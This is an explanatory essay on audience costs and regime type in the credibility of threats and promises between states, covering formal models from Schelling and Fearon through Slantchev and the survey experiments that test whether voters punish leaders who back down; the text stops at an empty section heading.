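# Audience costs and regime type in the credibility of international commitments

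## What makes a threat or a promise between states believable

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat or promise to another state and not keeping it. A president who announces that his country will defend an island, and then lets a neighbour take it, may lose votes, allies in his own party, or eventually his office. Audience costs might explain how governments can believe one another at all, because foreigners have some reason to expect a leader to keep a public pledge if breaking it would hurt him at home. They might also make some governments more believable than others. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon built a formal model in which democracies, whose leaders answer to voters, signal their intentions better than autocracies do, and scholars have argued about that claim ever since.

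The argument rests on an older problem, which is how to enforce agreements between states. Inside a country, the victim of a broken contract can go to court, and the court can call on the police. No such authority stands above states, and that is all political scientists mean by anarchy. The United Nations did little to change this. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, notes that neither its Secretary General nor the International Court of Justice ever had much actual power, and that the vetoes of the five permanent members often deadlock the Security Council.

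Some vocabulary is needed before going further, and a small dispute will supply the examples. Suppose two coastal states claim the same fishing ground.

A *threat* is a statement that one side will harm the other if it does, or fails to do, something specific, such as "our coast guard will seize any trawler that crosses this line." A *promise* commits the speaker to something the other side wants, as when one government offers fifty fishing licences a year in return for quiet on the boundary. An *assurance* is a promise meant to persuade the other state that the speaker will not attack or exploit it, such as the stronger state's statement that its new patrol boats will stay on its own side of the line. *Resolve* is the willingness to fight or accept losses rather than concede. In this dispute, it is how many winters of patrols, or how much lost trade, a government would accept before giving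 up the fish. *Cheap talk* is a statement that carries no penalty for making or breaking it, such as a foreign ministry's remark that it views the matter with grave concern. A *credible commitment* is a threat or promise that the other side believes the speaker will carry out. The licence offer is more credible if parliament has already written the fifty licences into law.

A threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it the punishment. Schelling first made this point, and *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) repeats it: "stop or I'll shoot" must also convey "and if you do I won't." For example, trawler captains who expect the coast guard to seize their boats wherever they fish have no reason to respect a fishing boundary.

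### Why states bluff

The lack of a court matters more because governments have reason to lie. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows why with a simple model. State A can seize as much of a disputed territory as it likes, and state B then either accepts the loss or goes to war to reverse it. If A would win that war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost B a share *c* of the territory's value, war leaves B with 1 − *p* − *c* on average, so B will accept any seizure smaller than *p* + *c*. Suppose the two armies have even chances. If war would cost B the equivalent of a fifth of the territory, B will accept losing up to 70 percent of it. If war would cost B only a twentieth, B will fight over any loss above 55 percent.

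B knows its own *c*, but A has to guess it. If A's own costs of war are not too high, its best guess carries some risk of war.

B cannot reduce the danger of war just by announcing how much it will tolerate. If A believed such announcements and demanded less after hearing a tough one, every B, weak or strong, would have reason to make the toughest announcement available, even if it dreaded war. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand it would have made if B had stayed silent. This can happen without either state being irrational or unusually dishonest.

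Fearon uses July 1914 as his historical case. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not accept Austrian threats or military moves against the Serbs. He meant it, but the warning made little impression in Berlin because a bluffing Russia would have said the same. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

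Concealment also did damage. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly he supported Austria, because the truth would have made Germany look like the aggressor to the British public and to the Social Democrats at home. For the same reason, he avoided asking London directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have grasped the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

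Even cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty, can sometimes convey information. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) modelled crises in which a threatened state can arm, mobilize, look for new allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. With those responses available, cheap talk between adversaries can change what each believes about the other's intentions. How much it conveys depends on what the two sides believed beforehand.

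### Gaining by giving up choices

B needs to make a statement that a weaker-willed B would not dare to make. The economist Thomas Schelling described how to produce one decades before Fearon's model. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he hit on the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of a book on game theory. He then spent five years watching it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations under the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. He set out the idea in full in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980; first edition 1960), where he argued that, paradoxically, a party's hold over an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself."

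His plainest illustration is a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all. That is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. The buyer gains by making it worse for himself to pay more, because a seller who has seen the contract must take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

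Schelling noted that the seller can pay the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment holds only to the extent that the adversary cannot get it cancelled, and it helps only if the adversary can see it.

Public opinion can help make a commitment believable because a government cannot pay a whole electorate to forget it. Schelling observed that national representatives often make public statements before a negotiation to stir up opinion that will not let them make concessions. This tactic requires the public to know both the opening position and the final outcome, so a rival without such an audience may press for secret talks. Schelling noted in passing that a democratic government's ability to bind itself through public opinion "may be different" from a totalitarian government's, but he did not say which would find it easier.

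If both parties use this method to bind themselves to incompatible positions, neither can compromise, and they are stuck with an outcome that neither wanted.

Schelling treated promises separately from threats. Law textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and it is a privilege because no one would lend to a company that nobody could sue. States lack this privilege, so they have trouble making believable promises even when they are sincere. Schelling compared them to a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear to keep quiet, when neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

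He suggested some partial substitutes. One is to split a large exchange into small ones, so that each side risks little at any step and both can see what continued trust is worth. Another is to write the bargain in terms of something the other side can observe, even if that is not what it really cares about. If a country agrees to promote exports "as much as possible", no one can tell whether it did. For the same reason, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to wreck the island.

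A party can also pledge its reputation. If a leader breaks his word, other states may stop believing what his state says. This is a *reputation cost*, whereas an audience cost comes from people at home. A broken promise can bring on either or both.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Schelling's examples mix several kinds of cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) sorts them into two. A leader *ties his hands* by creating a cost that he will incur only if he fails to follow through. The standard example is a televised vow to defend an ally, which exposes him to audience costs if he breaks it. A leader *sinks costs* by incurring them when he sends the signal, whatever the state does later, as when a government spends money to mobilize troops.

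Tying hands and sinking costs can both separate serious leaders from bluffers, but in different ways. As Yoder points out, an honest leader loses nothing by tying his hands, because he intends to keep his word and will never face the penalty for breaking it. A resolved leader should therefore tie his hands as tightly as he can, so a cautious, partly binding statement reveals a lack of resolve. Sunk costs are informative because few governments will spend heavily to prepare for something they do not mean to do, but honest governments must bear the expense too.

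In Fearon's model of the two signals, leaders never bluff with either kind. If they send a signal, they do not back down when challenged. The model also finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. A leader who has tied his hands wins more concessions from opponents who believe him, but if an opponent challenges him anyway, he has closed off his own retreat. Fearon acknowledged that the no-bluffing result is too clean, and he left open the question of why its logic fails in some real cases.

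Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. Slantchev argues that military moves cost money immediately and also tie the hands of the government that orders them. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, gives the example of an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the base is a sunk cost, but its upkeep, which he puts at about $260 million a year, must be paid in the future whether or not anyone attacks. He calls such payments installment costs. He also identifies reducible costs, which a state pays now and can recover by keeping its word.

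Quek then tested all four types of cost in experiments. Large costs of every type made signals more credible. Among small costs, only reducible ones helped, while sunk, tied-hands and installment costs were no more convincing than no cost at all. If these results carry over to real governments, whether an audience cost makes a threat or promise believable depends largely on its size.

Reiter argues that leaders avoid tying their hands, because a government that has given up its freedom to stay out of a war may end up in the wrong one. By his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough to let a signatory stay out of an ally's war without violating it, and governments that want to look serious prefer to sink costs. This conflicts with Fearon's finding that leaders do better by tying their hands. The two may partly be weighing different things, since Reiter's argument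 depends on how catastrophic an unwanted war would be. He also limits it to commitments to fight, leaving open how leaders handle other pledges.

States offering assurances tend to exaggerate how well they get along with others. Yoder argues that honest signals are scarcer in this situation than in territorial disputes, where states exaggerate how much they disagree. A state that cuts its forces to show goodwill also weakens itself against third parties, so even a peaceful government hesitates to do it. A rising power has good reason to behave well while it is still weak, whatever it plans for later, so its good behaviour proves little. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation with American-led institutions left observers in Washington unsure what it would do with more power.

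### Who can remove the leader

An audience can impose audience costs only if it has some power over the leader, and the strongest such power is the ability to remove him from office. In this literature, regime types differ largely in who has that ability. In a democracy, voters have it through reasonably fair and competitive elections.

Autocracies differ a good deal. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, catalogued 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. In each, they look for the leadership group, the small set of people who actually make the most important decisions and whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. These are senior party figures in a party regime, officers in a military regime, and members of the royal family and court in a monarchy. In a personalist regime, one man controls appointments and the security forces, so the people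 around him can hardly punish him. Qaddafi in Libya and Saleh in Yemen had this kind of personal discretion.

A constitution is a poor guide to what kind of autocracy a country has. Geddes and colleagues stress that many autocracies hide their real rules behind a façade of democratic institutions, and that a military regime and a personalist one can look identical on paper. Outsiders have to judge whether the generals or party elders could remove the leader, who has good reason to conceal this from them.

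The United States and China have begun to exchange pledges on artificial intelligence (AI). An American president answers to voters, while a Chinese leader answers to whoever inside the Communist Party could remove him, if anyone could. No court will enforce the pledges, so each government has to judge how likely the other is to keep its word.

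## 1994 to 2006: the argument that democracies signal more credibly

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled an international crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders whose citizens are watching. Backing down damages a leader more the longer the confrontation lasts, so a leader who stays in it gives his rival some evidence of how far he will go. Fearon's conclusion that democracies signal more credibly depends on a further assumption from outside the model, that democratic leaders lose more by backing down. Much of the theoretical work of the next twelve years concerned whether that assumption is right.

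### How a public threat changes a leader's choice

Suppose a leader values a war at −30 and a quiet retreat at 0. If he has said nothing in public, he retreats. Now suppose he first makes a threat on television, as John F. Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis, and that backing down would then do him 50 points of damage at home. Retreat is now worth −50 and war is still worth −30, so he fights. He doesn't want war any more than before, but like the buyer in Schelling's house sale, he has made his alternative worse.

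A leader's threat helps him only if his rival understands that backing down would hurt him at home. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, uses a three-move game to show why. Leader A challenges leader B, B concedes or resists, and if B resists, A either fights or backs down. B concedes if he thinks A would rather fight than face the reaction at home, provided the prize is not worth a war to B. But if B guesses that backing down would do 10 units of damage to A when it would really do 50, B resists because he thinks A is bluffing, and A fights.

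The size of the penalty also affects which leaders make threats. Suppose the same leader wants a prize worth 10 and expects rivals to give way six times in ten. If the penalty for a broken threat is 10, bluffing is worthwhile, because his expected gain of 6 exceeds his expected loss of 4. If the penalty is 20, his expected loss rises to 8 and he makes no threat. If it is 50, he could no longer back down, so a threat would carry a four-in-ten chance of war, and he would again make none. He might still threaten if he expected nearly every rival to give way, but he would then have to fight any that did not.

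*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses these cases with a formal model. In the model, a large audience cost deters rivals either by discouraging unresolved leaders from making threats or by committing those leaders to fight. When it commits them to fight, there are more wars than if states signalled by sinking costs, because some crises that would have ended in a retreat end in fighting. Small audience costs also produce more wars, because they leave room for bluffing, and rivals sometimes test a threat they doubt when the leader meant it.

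### What the rival learns

Suppose that 40 percent of leaders are resolved and that the rival cannot tell which ones. If every leader makes threats, resolved or not, the rival learns nothing from a threat and still puts the chance that it faces a resolved leader at 40 percent.

Suppose instead that, out of 100 leaders, all 40 resolved ones make threats, but audience costs deter all but 15 of the 60 unresolved ones. A rival that hears a threat should now believe it faces a resolved leader with probability 40/55, or about 73 percent.

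That can be enough to change what the rival does. Suppose the rival would gain 10 by calling a bluff and lose 10 in a war. It should then resist whenever it thinks the chance that the other state is resolved is below 50 percent, so it would resist at 40 percent but give way at 73 percent.

### A crisis as a waiting contest

Fearon's full model spreads these choices over time. Two states dispute a prize, and at every moment each can attack, quit or escalate. If either attacks, war follows. If one quits, the other takes the prize, and the leader who quit incurs an audience cost that grows with the length of the crisis. Each leader knows his own expected losses from war but has only a rough idea of the other's. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the game with an audience cost that grows at a steady rate.

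If a leader would lose 30 by going to war and his audience cost rises by 3 a week, then for the first ten weeks he would lose less by retreating than by fighting. After that he would lose more by retreating, so he will not back down. If his audience cost rose by only 1 a week, he would take thirty weeks to reach the same point.

A leader who expects to back down eventually has no reason to wait unless the other side might back down first, because backing down does him more damage each week. So leaders who dread war drop out as the crisis goes on, and those who remain are increasingly the ones who would rather fight. Eventually every leader still in the contest, on both sides, prefers war to retreat. Waiting can then no longer make the other side back down, so the crisis ends in an attack.

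In an example with invented numbers, the prize is worth 30 to each side, and a leader's cost of war is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40. Audience costs rise by 3 a week in a democracy and by 1 a week in an autocracy. The point of no return comes at ten weeks, when audience costs reach 30 for the democratic leader and 10 for the autocrat. Leaders whose cost of war is below these amounts never back down, which describes three-quarters of democratic leaders but only a quarter of autocrats. Half of all autocrats concede at the outset, and another quarter drop out during the ten weeks. The chance that both sides hold out and go to war is a little under 19 percent.

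The two states in this example have the same stakes and the same range of war costs. The democracy does better only because its leader would face higher audience costs for backing down.

Some leaders in this game bluff, unlike those in Fearon's later model of tied hands and sunk costs. The remaining quarter of democratic leaders escalate, find that the autocrat has not quit, and then back down and suffer audience costs. If the 1994 model is right, anyone looking for audience costs in history should expect some leaders to have suffered them.

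Fearon also found that the visible balances of military power and interests have no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun. This goes against the conventional view that threats work better for the side with more power or more at stake. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* examines that view in more detail. Part of the explanation is that both governments could count each other's tanks beforehand and took the numbers into account when deciding whether to start a confrontation, so anything they learn during the crisis has to come from something else.

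Faster-rising audience costs may not always help. Özyurt keeps Fearon's rules but assumes that some leaders will never back down, whatever a war would cost, perhaps because they are sure their legislature would reject any concession. Other leaders can imitate them by holding out.

A democratic leader whose costs are rising quickly will keep waiting only if his opponent seems likely to back down soon. In the model's equilibrium, autocrats therefore back down faster than democrats do. This gives an autocrat who has not backed down an unexpected advantage, because he looks stubborn sooner. If the prize is worth 30 and war costs 40, the side with faster-rising costs has the better prospects when fewer than about 43 percent of leaders are stubborn, and the other side does when more are.

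Özyurt found that a higher initial audience cost always helps a government, but a faster increase in that cost can hurt it. His result concerns who wins the prize, though, and a government could communicate clearly and still do badly in the bargaining.

### The added assumption about democracies

In Fearon's game, the side whose audience costs rise faster is less likely to quit. The rules don't include elections, so this result applies to monarchies as well as democracies. A result specific to democracies requires the further assumption that their leaders' audience costs rise faster. According to Özyurt, Fearon put this forward as a "plausible working hypothesis".

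Fearon gave two reasons to expect democracies to signal more credibly. Elections give citizens a low-risk way to express disapproval, while people who want to remove a dictator usually have to risk a coup or an uprising. He also argued that a ruler who answers to nobody may be unable to promise credibly that he will punish himself for backing down, whereas foreigners know that an elected leader can be removed by the voters.

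If the assumption holds, it could help explain why democracies so rarely fight each other. Two democracies in a dispute would need fewer steps of escalation to learn each other's intentions. Fearon suggested that this might ease the security dilemma between them, in which one state's defensive measures tend to frighten another into arming. Early statistical work on past disputes, including Partell and Palmer's *Audience costs and interstate crises*, seemed to support him, though later researchers counted the cases again and came to doubt the finding.

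However, a leader's fear of losing office depends on how bad the loss would be as well as how likely it is. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, cites the political scientist Kenneth Schultz's point that democratic leaders lose office more easily but suffer much less when they do. Suppose backing down gives a president a 30 percent chance of losing office, and he regards retirement as a loss of 10. His expected loss is 3. A dictator with only a 5 percent chance of being overthrown, who regards prison or death as a loss of 100, has an expected loss of 5. Which regime has the larger audience costs depends on these probabilities and losses, which the theory does not specify.

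Politicians also disagree about whether a democratic leader or a dictator is more likely to lose power after backing down in a military confrontation. Tomz and three students interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons in 2006 and asked them this question. Forty-six percent chose the democratic leader, 32 percent chose the dictator, and 22 percent saw no difference. Those who chose the dictator argued that he has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. Some added that a dictator who loses power may well be killed, while a prime minister can retire.

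The sample was small, and the gap between 46 and 32 percent is within its margin of error. But if democratic leaders were obviously more vulnerable, more than half of the elected politicians sampled would probably have said so.

### Why voters would punish a leader for backing down

Fearon assumed that citizens punish a leader who escalates and then retreats, and he justified this by appealing to national honour. It isn't obvious that they would, since voters might be relieved to have avoided a war, or might understand that a sensible bluff sometimes fails. Tomz notes that Stephen Walt suggested they might even reward a leader for having tried.

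Fearon also argued that if citizens could write an employment contract for their leader, they would want it to penalize him for escalating and then backing down, because foreigners would take a leader with such a contract more seriously. Slantchev replied that "wishing a commitment does not make it credible". Once the leader has backed down, removing him does not win back the prize, so citizens need some other reason to punish him at that point.

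Alastair Smith's *International Crises and Domestic Politics* (1998) explains why voters might punish a leader who breaks his word. Smith assumed that a leader's ability affects how a crisis turns out, so voters can learn about his ability from the outcome. A competent leader can expect an intervention abroad to go fairly well, while an incompetent one expects it to go badly and would prefer to stay out, even if he has promised to intervene. When a leader breaks his word, voters infer that he expected to do badly and conclude that he isn't very good at his job. They replace him because they want someone more competent, whether or not they care about honour.

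This makes the punishment believable, since voters who remove the leader are acting in their own interest. It also explains why leaders like making threats. A firm statement deters enemies and makes the leader look capable at home, so every leader would make one if there were no penalty for going back on it.

Smith's account implies that audience costs are weaker when an election is not close. If voters are already sure that they want to keep a leader, or to get rid of him, one broken threat is unlikely to change their minds. Later experimental work fits his emphasis on ability. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), which discusses research done with Nicholas Sambanis, reports that citizens care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how well he manages the nation's reputation.

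Slantchev found two weaknesses in Smith's model. In its main solution, competent leaders make threats and carry them out, while the others make none, so voters never see a broken threat. Smith therefore had to assume that voters would judge a broken threat harshly, because they could not learn to do so from anything that happens in the model. Slantchev also objected that bluffing can be a leader's best strategy, as it sometimes is in Fearon's game. If a competent leader would also have bluffed, voters can infer little about competence from a failed bluff.

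The latter objection seems more serious. No leader is punished in Smith's model, which is awkward for the theory but could be true of the world. Leaders who expect punishment avoid the situations that would lead to it, so outsiders rarely see it happen. Because of this distortion, which political scientists call a *selection effect*, a shortage of punished leaders is weak evidence that voters would not punish them.

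### What an opposition party can reveal

Schultz (1998), in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, proposed another way democracy could make threats more believable, one that does not require voters to punish broken promises as such. In his model, the government and an opposition party each declare publicly whether they support using force, and the foreign rival hears both declarations. At the next election, voters judge the two parties by how the policy turned out.

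The opposition wants to win that election, so it considers how its position will look afterwards. It gains by speaking against a bluff that is likely to fail, but takes a risk if it opposes a government that is serious and likely to succeed. Schultz cites a 1996 newspaper report in which the American senator Sam Nunn said that opposing the Gulf War had ruined his chances of becoming president.

The opposition usually knows more about its own country's politics than a foreign rival does, and it has a partisan interest in criticizing the government. When it backs the government's threat anyway, the rival has better evidence that the threat is real.

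In the earlier example, the rival put the chance of resolve at 73 percent after hearing the threat. Suppose the opposition supports 80 percent of genuine threats and 20 percent of bluffs. If it supports this threat, the rival's estimate should rise to about 91 percent. If it opposes the threat, the estimate should fall back to about 40 percent, its level before the threat. A government that expects this has less reason to bluff.

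Schultz found that adding an opposition party of this kind lowers the probability of war, because the rival is better informed. In Fearon's account, a president's threat is strong because the president would suffer for not carrying it out. Schultz's account differs in predicting that the same president, with the same voters, could make a weak threat one year and a strong one the next, depending on what the other party says.

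The evidence an opposition gives is inconclusive. Kristopher Ramsay's *Politics at the Water's Edge* (2004), which has a related model, opens with a complaint about the effect of Labour Party speeches during the Suez crisis of 1956. Labour opposed using force against Egypt, which had nationalized the Suez Canal. The British government attacked anyway, so anyone in Cairo who had taken Labour's dissent as a sign that the government was bluffing would have been wrong.

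### Whether citizens can find out

Both explanations depend on voters knowing enough to judge. Slantchev argued that this assumption most needed explaining, and that elections do not guarantee it.

Slantchev began by asking when citizens would want to punish a leader. They have no reason to punish one who shares their goals and has acted as they would have, even if things went badly. A leader who cares more about the dispute than they do may take risks they dislike, but then they would punish him for going to war. They would punish him for backing down only if they minded the retreat more than he did. Slantchev thought this possible but uncommon, because public opinion in a crisis more often resists escalation. He suggested that opposition in the United States to invading Iraq may have led Saddam Hussein to doubt George W. Bush's threat.

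In Slantchev's model, the leader and the opposition both know whether a policy is good or bad, but citizens have to work it out. Suppose citizens start out thinking there is an even chance that their leader is competent, and that competent leaders choose good policies three times in four while incompetent ones do so one time in four. If citizens learn that the policy was bad, their confidence that he is competent should drop from 50 percent to 25. The leader therefore has an incentive to conceal a bad policy, and the opposition has an incentive to call any policy bad, even a good one.

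The leader can also repress the opposition, but how much this harms the leader depends on the regime. In a harsh autocracy it does the leader little harm, so the opposition praises everything. In a democracy it would do the leader too much harm to threaten, so the opposition can criticize everything. In both cases, citizens learn nothing from what the opposition says.

Citizens can rely on what the politicians do only when the cost of repression is intermediate. Repression is then worthwhile for a leader defending a good policy but not for one defending a bad policy, so the opposition attacks only bad policies. This range is narrow. In Slantchev's numerical example, where the cost of repression can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it has to be between about 0.66 and 0.73.

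As a result, Slantchev predicted that audience costs from this source would be almost absent in autocracies, highest in mixed regimes and lower again in democracies. His example is the Argentine junta that invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. He counted Argentina as a mixed regime because the military's hold on power had weakened by then. The public was furious when newspapers reported the garrison's surrender. The junta soon replaced its leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, and the armed forces gave way to an elected government the following year.

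Argentina is an imperfect example because it lost a war rather than backing down from a threat. Still, the case shows that a regime without free elections can be vulnerable to bad news from abroad once its people hear it.

In Slantchev's model, the press restores democracies' advantage. He added a source of information that isn't seeking office, such as a newspaper, and allowed it to be biased and often mistaken. Persisting with a bad policy is riskier for a leader when citizens have some chance of discovering it for themselves. In his example, when the press is poor at exposing failures, even a distrusted leader persists with a bad policy about 12 percent of the time, and a popular one always does. When the press is good at exposing them, a distrusted leader almost never does, and the most popular leaders do so only about 5 percent of the time.

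A government's credibility should therefore depend partly on how free its press is. A democracy with weak legal protection for journalists might generate smaller audience costs than its elections suggest, and an autocracy that tolerates some reporting might generate small ones. Even a well-protected press can lack facts in a crisis. Slantchev noted that the British Ministry of Defence kept considerable control over information during the Falklands War.

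A leader's popularity also reduces his credibility, because supporters who trust him are slow to believe that he has failed. Voters also need a real alternative in order to punish a leader at the polls. In 1968, the Vietnam War was the main concern of most American voters, but they could hardly tell Richard Nixon's position on it from Hubert Humphrey's. Slantchev inferred that Nixon could not have used the threat of electoral punishment to convince North Vietnam of his resolve, and thought this might partly explain why North Vietnam held out for so long.

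Slantchev's model conflicts with Schultz's on the value of an opposition because they differ on whether voters punish an opposition party for being wrong. Schultz assumed that voters hold both parties to account for the positions they took. In Slantchev's model, the opposition risks nothing by claiming failure every time, so nobody has reason to listen to it. He acknowledged that the opposition would be more honest if voters punished it for bad predictions, but he thought somebody would first have to explain why they would bother. Nunn's regret about the Gulf War suggests that some politicians do expect to be punished. If they are right, a democracy can get useful information from its opposition as well as its newspapers, and a foreign government has reason to follow both.

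## 2004 to 2021: experiments on whether voters punish a broken threat

Fearon, Smith and Slantchev disagreed about why citizens would punish a leader for backing down, but their models could not show whether citizens actually do. The selection effect also makes the fates of leaders who backed down poor evidence.

### Why real crises hide audience costs

Suppose 100 leaders have each made a public threat that a rival has ignored. Fifty would lose 4 points of approval by backing down, and the other fifty would lose 30. Any of them would lose 10 points by fighting, so the first fifty back down and the rest go to war. A historian who studies the retreats will find an average loss of 4 points and may conclude that audience costs are trivial. If all 100 leaders had backed down, the average would have been 17.

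The historian's sample also leaves out any leaders who foresaw a large loss and never made a threat. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, describe an extreme version of this selection effect, in which leaders would foresee any audience costs large enough to observe and so never back down. They add that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science.

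A survey experiment avoids the problem because the leader no longer chooses what to do. The researcher invents a crisis and randomly assigns some respondents to read that the president backed down and others to read that he did something else. Random assignment should make the groups much alike in party, age and attitudes to war, so a large difference in their approval of the president must come from what they read about him.

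### Tomz's experiment

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used this method to produce the first direct evidence of audience costs. He surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults over the internet in 2004. Every respondent read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Tomz also varied the invader's strength, motives and form of government, and whether the invasion would affect America's safety and economy, so that the result would not depend on one scenario.

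Some respondents then read that the president stayed out, while others read that he threatened to use force and did not follow through. Both versions ended with the invader in control of its neighbour and no American troops sent, so they differed only in whether the president had made a threat.

Of the respondents who read about the empty threat, 49 percent disapproved of how the president had handled the crisis, compared with 33 percent of those who read that he stayed out. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 22. This is a sizeable penalty, but about half of those who read about the empty threat did not disapprove.

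Tomz also tested versions in which the president escalated further before backing down, and found that the penalty grew with the level of escalation. This gives some support to Fearon's waiting contest, in which retreat becomes more damaging as the crisis goes on, although escalating further is not quite the same as waiting longer. The penalty appeared throughout the population and was especially strong among politically active citizens. It also varied with the balance of power and the stakes for the United States.

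He also found preliminary evidence that people disapproved partly because they were concerned that backing down would hurt the country's reputation, much as Fearon had supposed when he wrote about national honour.

Other researchers have repeatedly found the basic effect, including in the July and August 2021 experiment that *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes. Later disputes have mostly been about what respondents object to, which matters because only some objections would make a threat more believable.

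### Anger at the threat itself

A respondent who disapproves of an empty threat may dislike that the president broke his word, or may think he should never have threatened war. Tomz's comparison cannot separate these reactions, because the president who stayed out from the start neither made a threat nor broke his word.

*Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) separates voters' anger at the broken word, which it calls an inconsistency cost, from their anger at the threat itself, which it calls a belligerence cost. Measuring each requires a third group of respondents, who read that the president made the threat and carried it out. In an invented example, 60 percent approve of a president who stays out, 53 percent approve of one who threatens and then fights, and 44 percent approve of one who threatens and then backs down. The total penalty for the empty threat is 16 points.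 Seven of those points are a belligerence cost, because the president loses them even if he keeps his word. The other nine are an inconsistency cost.

Only the nine points can tie a leader's hands. He loses the seven points by making the threat, whatever he does next, so they give him no reason to fight rather than retreat. In Fearon's terms, a belligerence cost is a sunk cost. A rival may still learn something from it, since a leader who didn't care about the dispute would not want to lose seven points over it.

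Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. Their division between the two costs is a little rough, because a president who carries out his threat has also started a fight, and some respondents will disapprove of that. But they seem right to correct the estimate downward. Treating Tomz's 16 points as a measure of what holds a president to his word probably reads too much into them.

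The mixture also depends on who supports the leader. In later work, the same two researchers found that liberals care less about inconsistency than conservatives do. A president whose voters are mostly hawks may therefore face considerable pressure to follow through on a public threat. If his voters are mostly doves, he may lose support as soon as he makes the threat and then feel little pressure to carry it out.

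### Anger at the result

In *What Is the Mechanism Underlying Audience Costs?*, Nomikos and Sambanis (2019) make the more damaging criticism that respondents mainly punish a president who looks incompetent, meaning unable to bring about the outcome the audience wants or expects.

Critics of the standard experiment argue that it leaves out too much. Participants who read only that the president "stayed out" have to guess whether he had a good reason, while those who read that he "backed down" may guess that he learned something alarming about the enemy. The two groups may therefore differ in how capable they think the president is, and their approval will reflect those guesses as well as any dislike of a broken promise.

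Nomikos reports on the blog Duck of Minerva that perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval in one of their experiments, far more than inconsistency did. The two researchers also supplied some of the missing information by telling respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When respondents thought it would probably succeed, they approved less of a president who stayed out. Backing down then looked less bad by comparison, so the measured audience cost shrank.

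In another of their tests, some respondents read about an American president and others about the leader of a named foreign country. Americans disapproved of the foreign leader for backing down too, though they should not have minded much if they punish empty threats because they care about America's honour. The gap in approval between staying out and backing down was smaller for foreign leaders, almost entirely because Americans thought worse of foreign leaders who stayed out, rather than because they were more forgiving of those who bluffed.

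This result weakens the explanation based on national honour more than it weakens the theory of audience costs. A leader who expects to lose votes for breaking his word has a reason to keep it, whether his voters care about the nation's reputation or just dislike people who say one thing and do another. Nomikos suspects that the survey creates some of this dislike, because respondents who know almost nothing about a leader except that he was inconsistent have little else to judge him by. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the penalty is smaller outside the survey.

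The finding on competence is harder to reconcile with audience cost theory. Voters in Smith's 1998 model also care about competence, but they recognise an incompetent leader by his broken promise. If voters instead judge competence by the outcome, a president who lets the neighbour fall can look just as incompetent whether or not he first made a threat. Having made the threat then adds little to his losses if he backs down, and so gives him little extra reason to fight.

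On this view, a threat is believable mainly when voters want the leader to carry it out. Nomikos's example is Iran in 2019, when a poll found only 12 percent of Americans would support a pre-emptive attack. He expected few voters to punish Donald Trump for threatening Iran and then doing nothing. An Iranian official could have worked this out from the poll alone.

Nomikos suggests that most of the public is probably not concerned about reputation. He cites research showing that women tend to prefer more peaceful options in a crisis than men do, and his own unfinished work showing that Latino respondents care less about America's reputation than white respondents do. These differences don't show that most people are unconcerned, because those who care less about reputation may still care somewhat, and Tomz found the penalty across the whole population.

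### Excuses

In Tomz's script, the president gives no reason for backing down, but real presidents nearly always give one. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested the effect of doing so in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) and found that a president can shrink the penalty by saying that new information has changed his mind. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues also tested reactions to leaders who break a promise to stay out of a war. They found that this kind of justification helps most when the president is retreating from a threat.

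An available excuse weakens a public threat, just as Schelling's house buyer is in a weaker position if he can cancel his bet for little money. A president who can point to new intelligence may be able to back out of a threat just by giving a speech. The public often cannot check the intelligence, and a foreign rival knows that.

Accepting excuses may also be useful, because voters who punished every reversal would push leaders into wars that no longer made sense after circumstances changed. If voters accept good reasons and reject bad ones, a threat can still keep a leader from backing down just because he lost his nerve. That requires someone to expose the bad reasons, so Slantchev's question about the press and the opposition applies here too.

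### Named presidents and party loyalty

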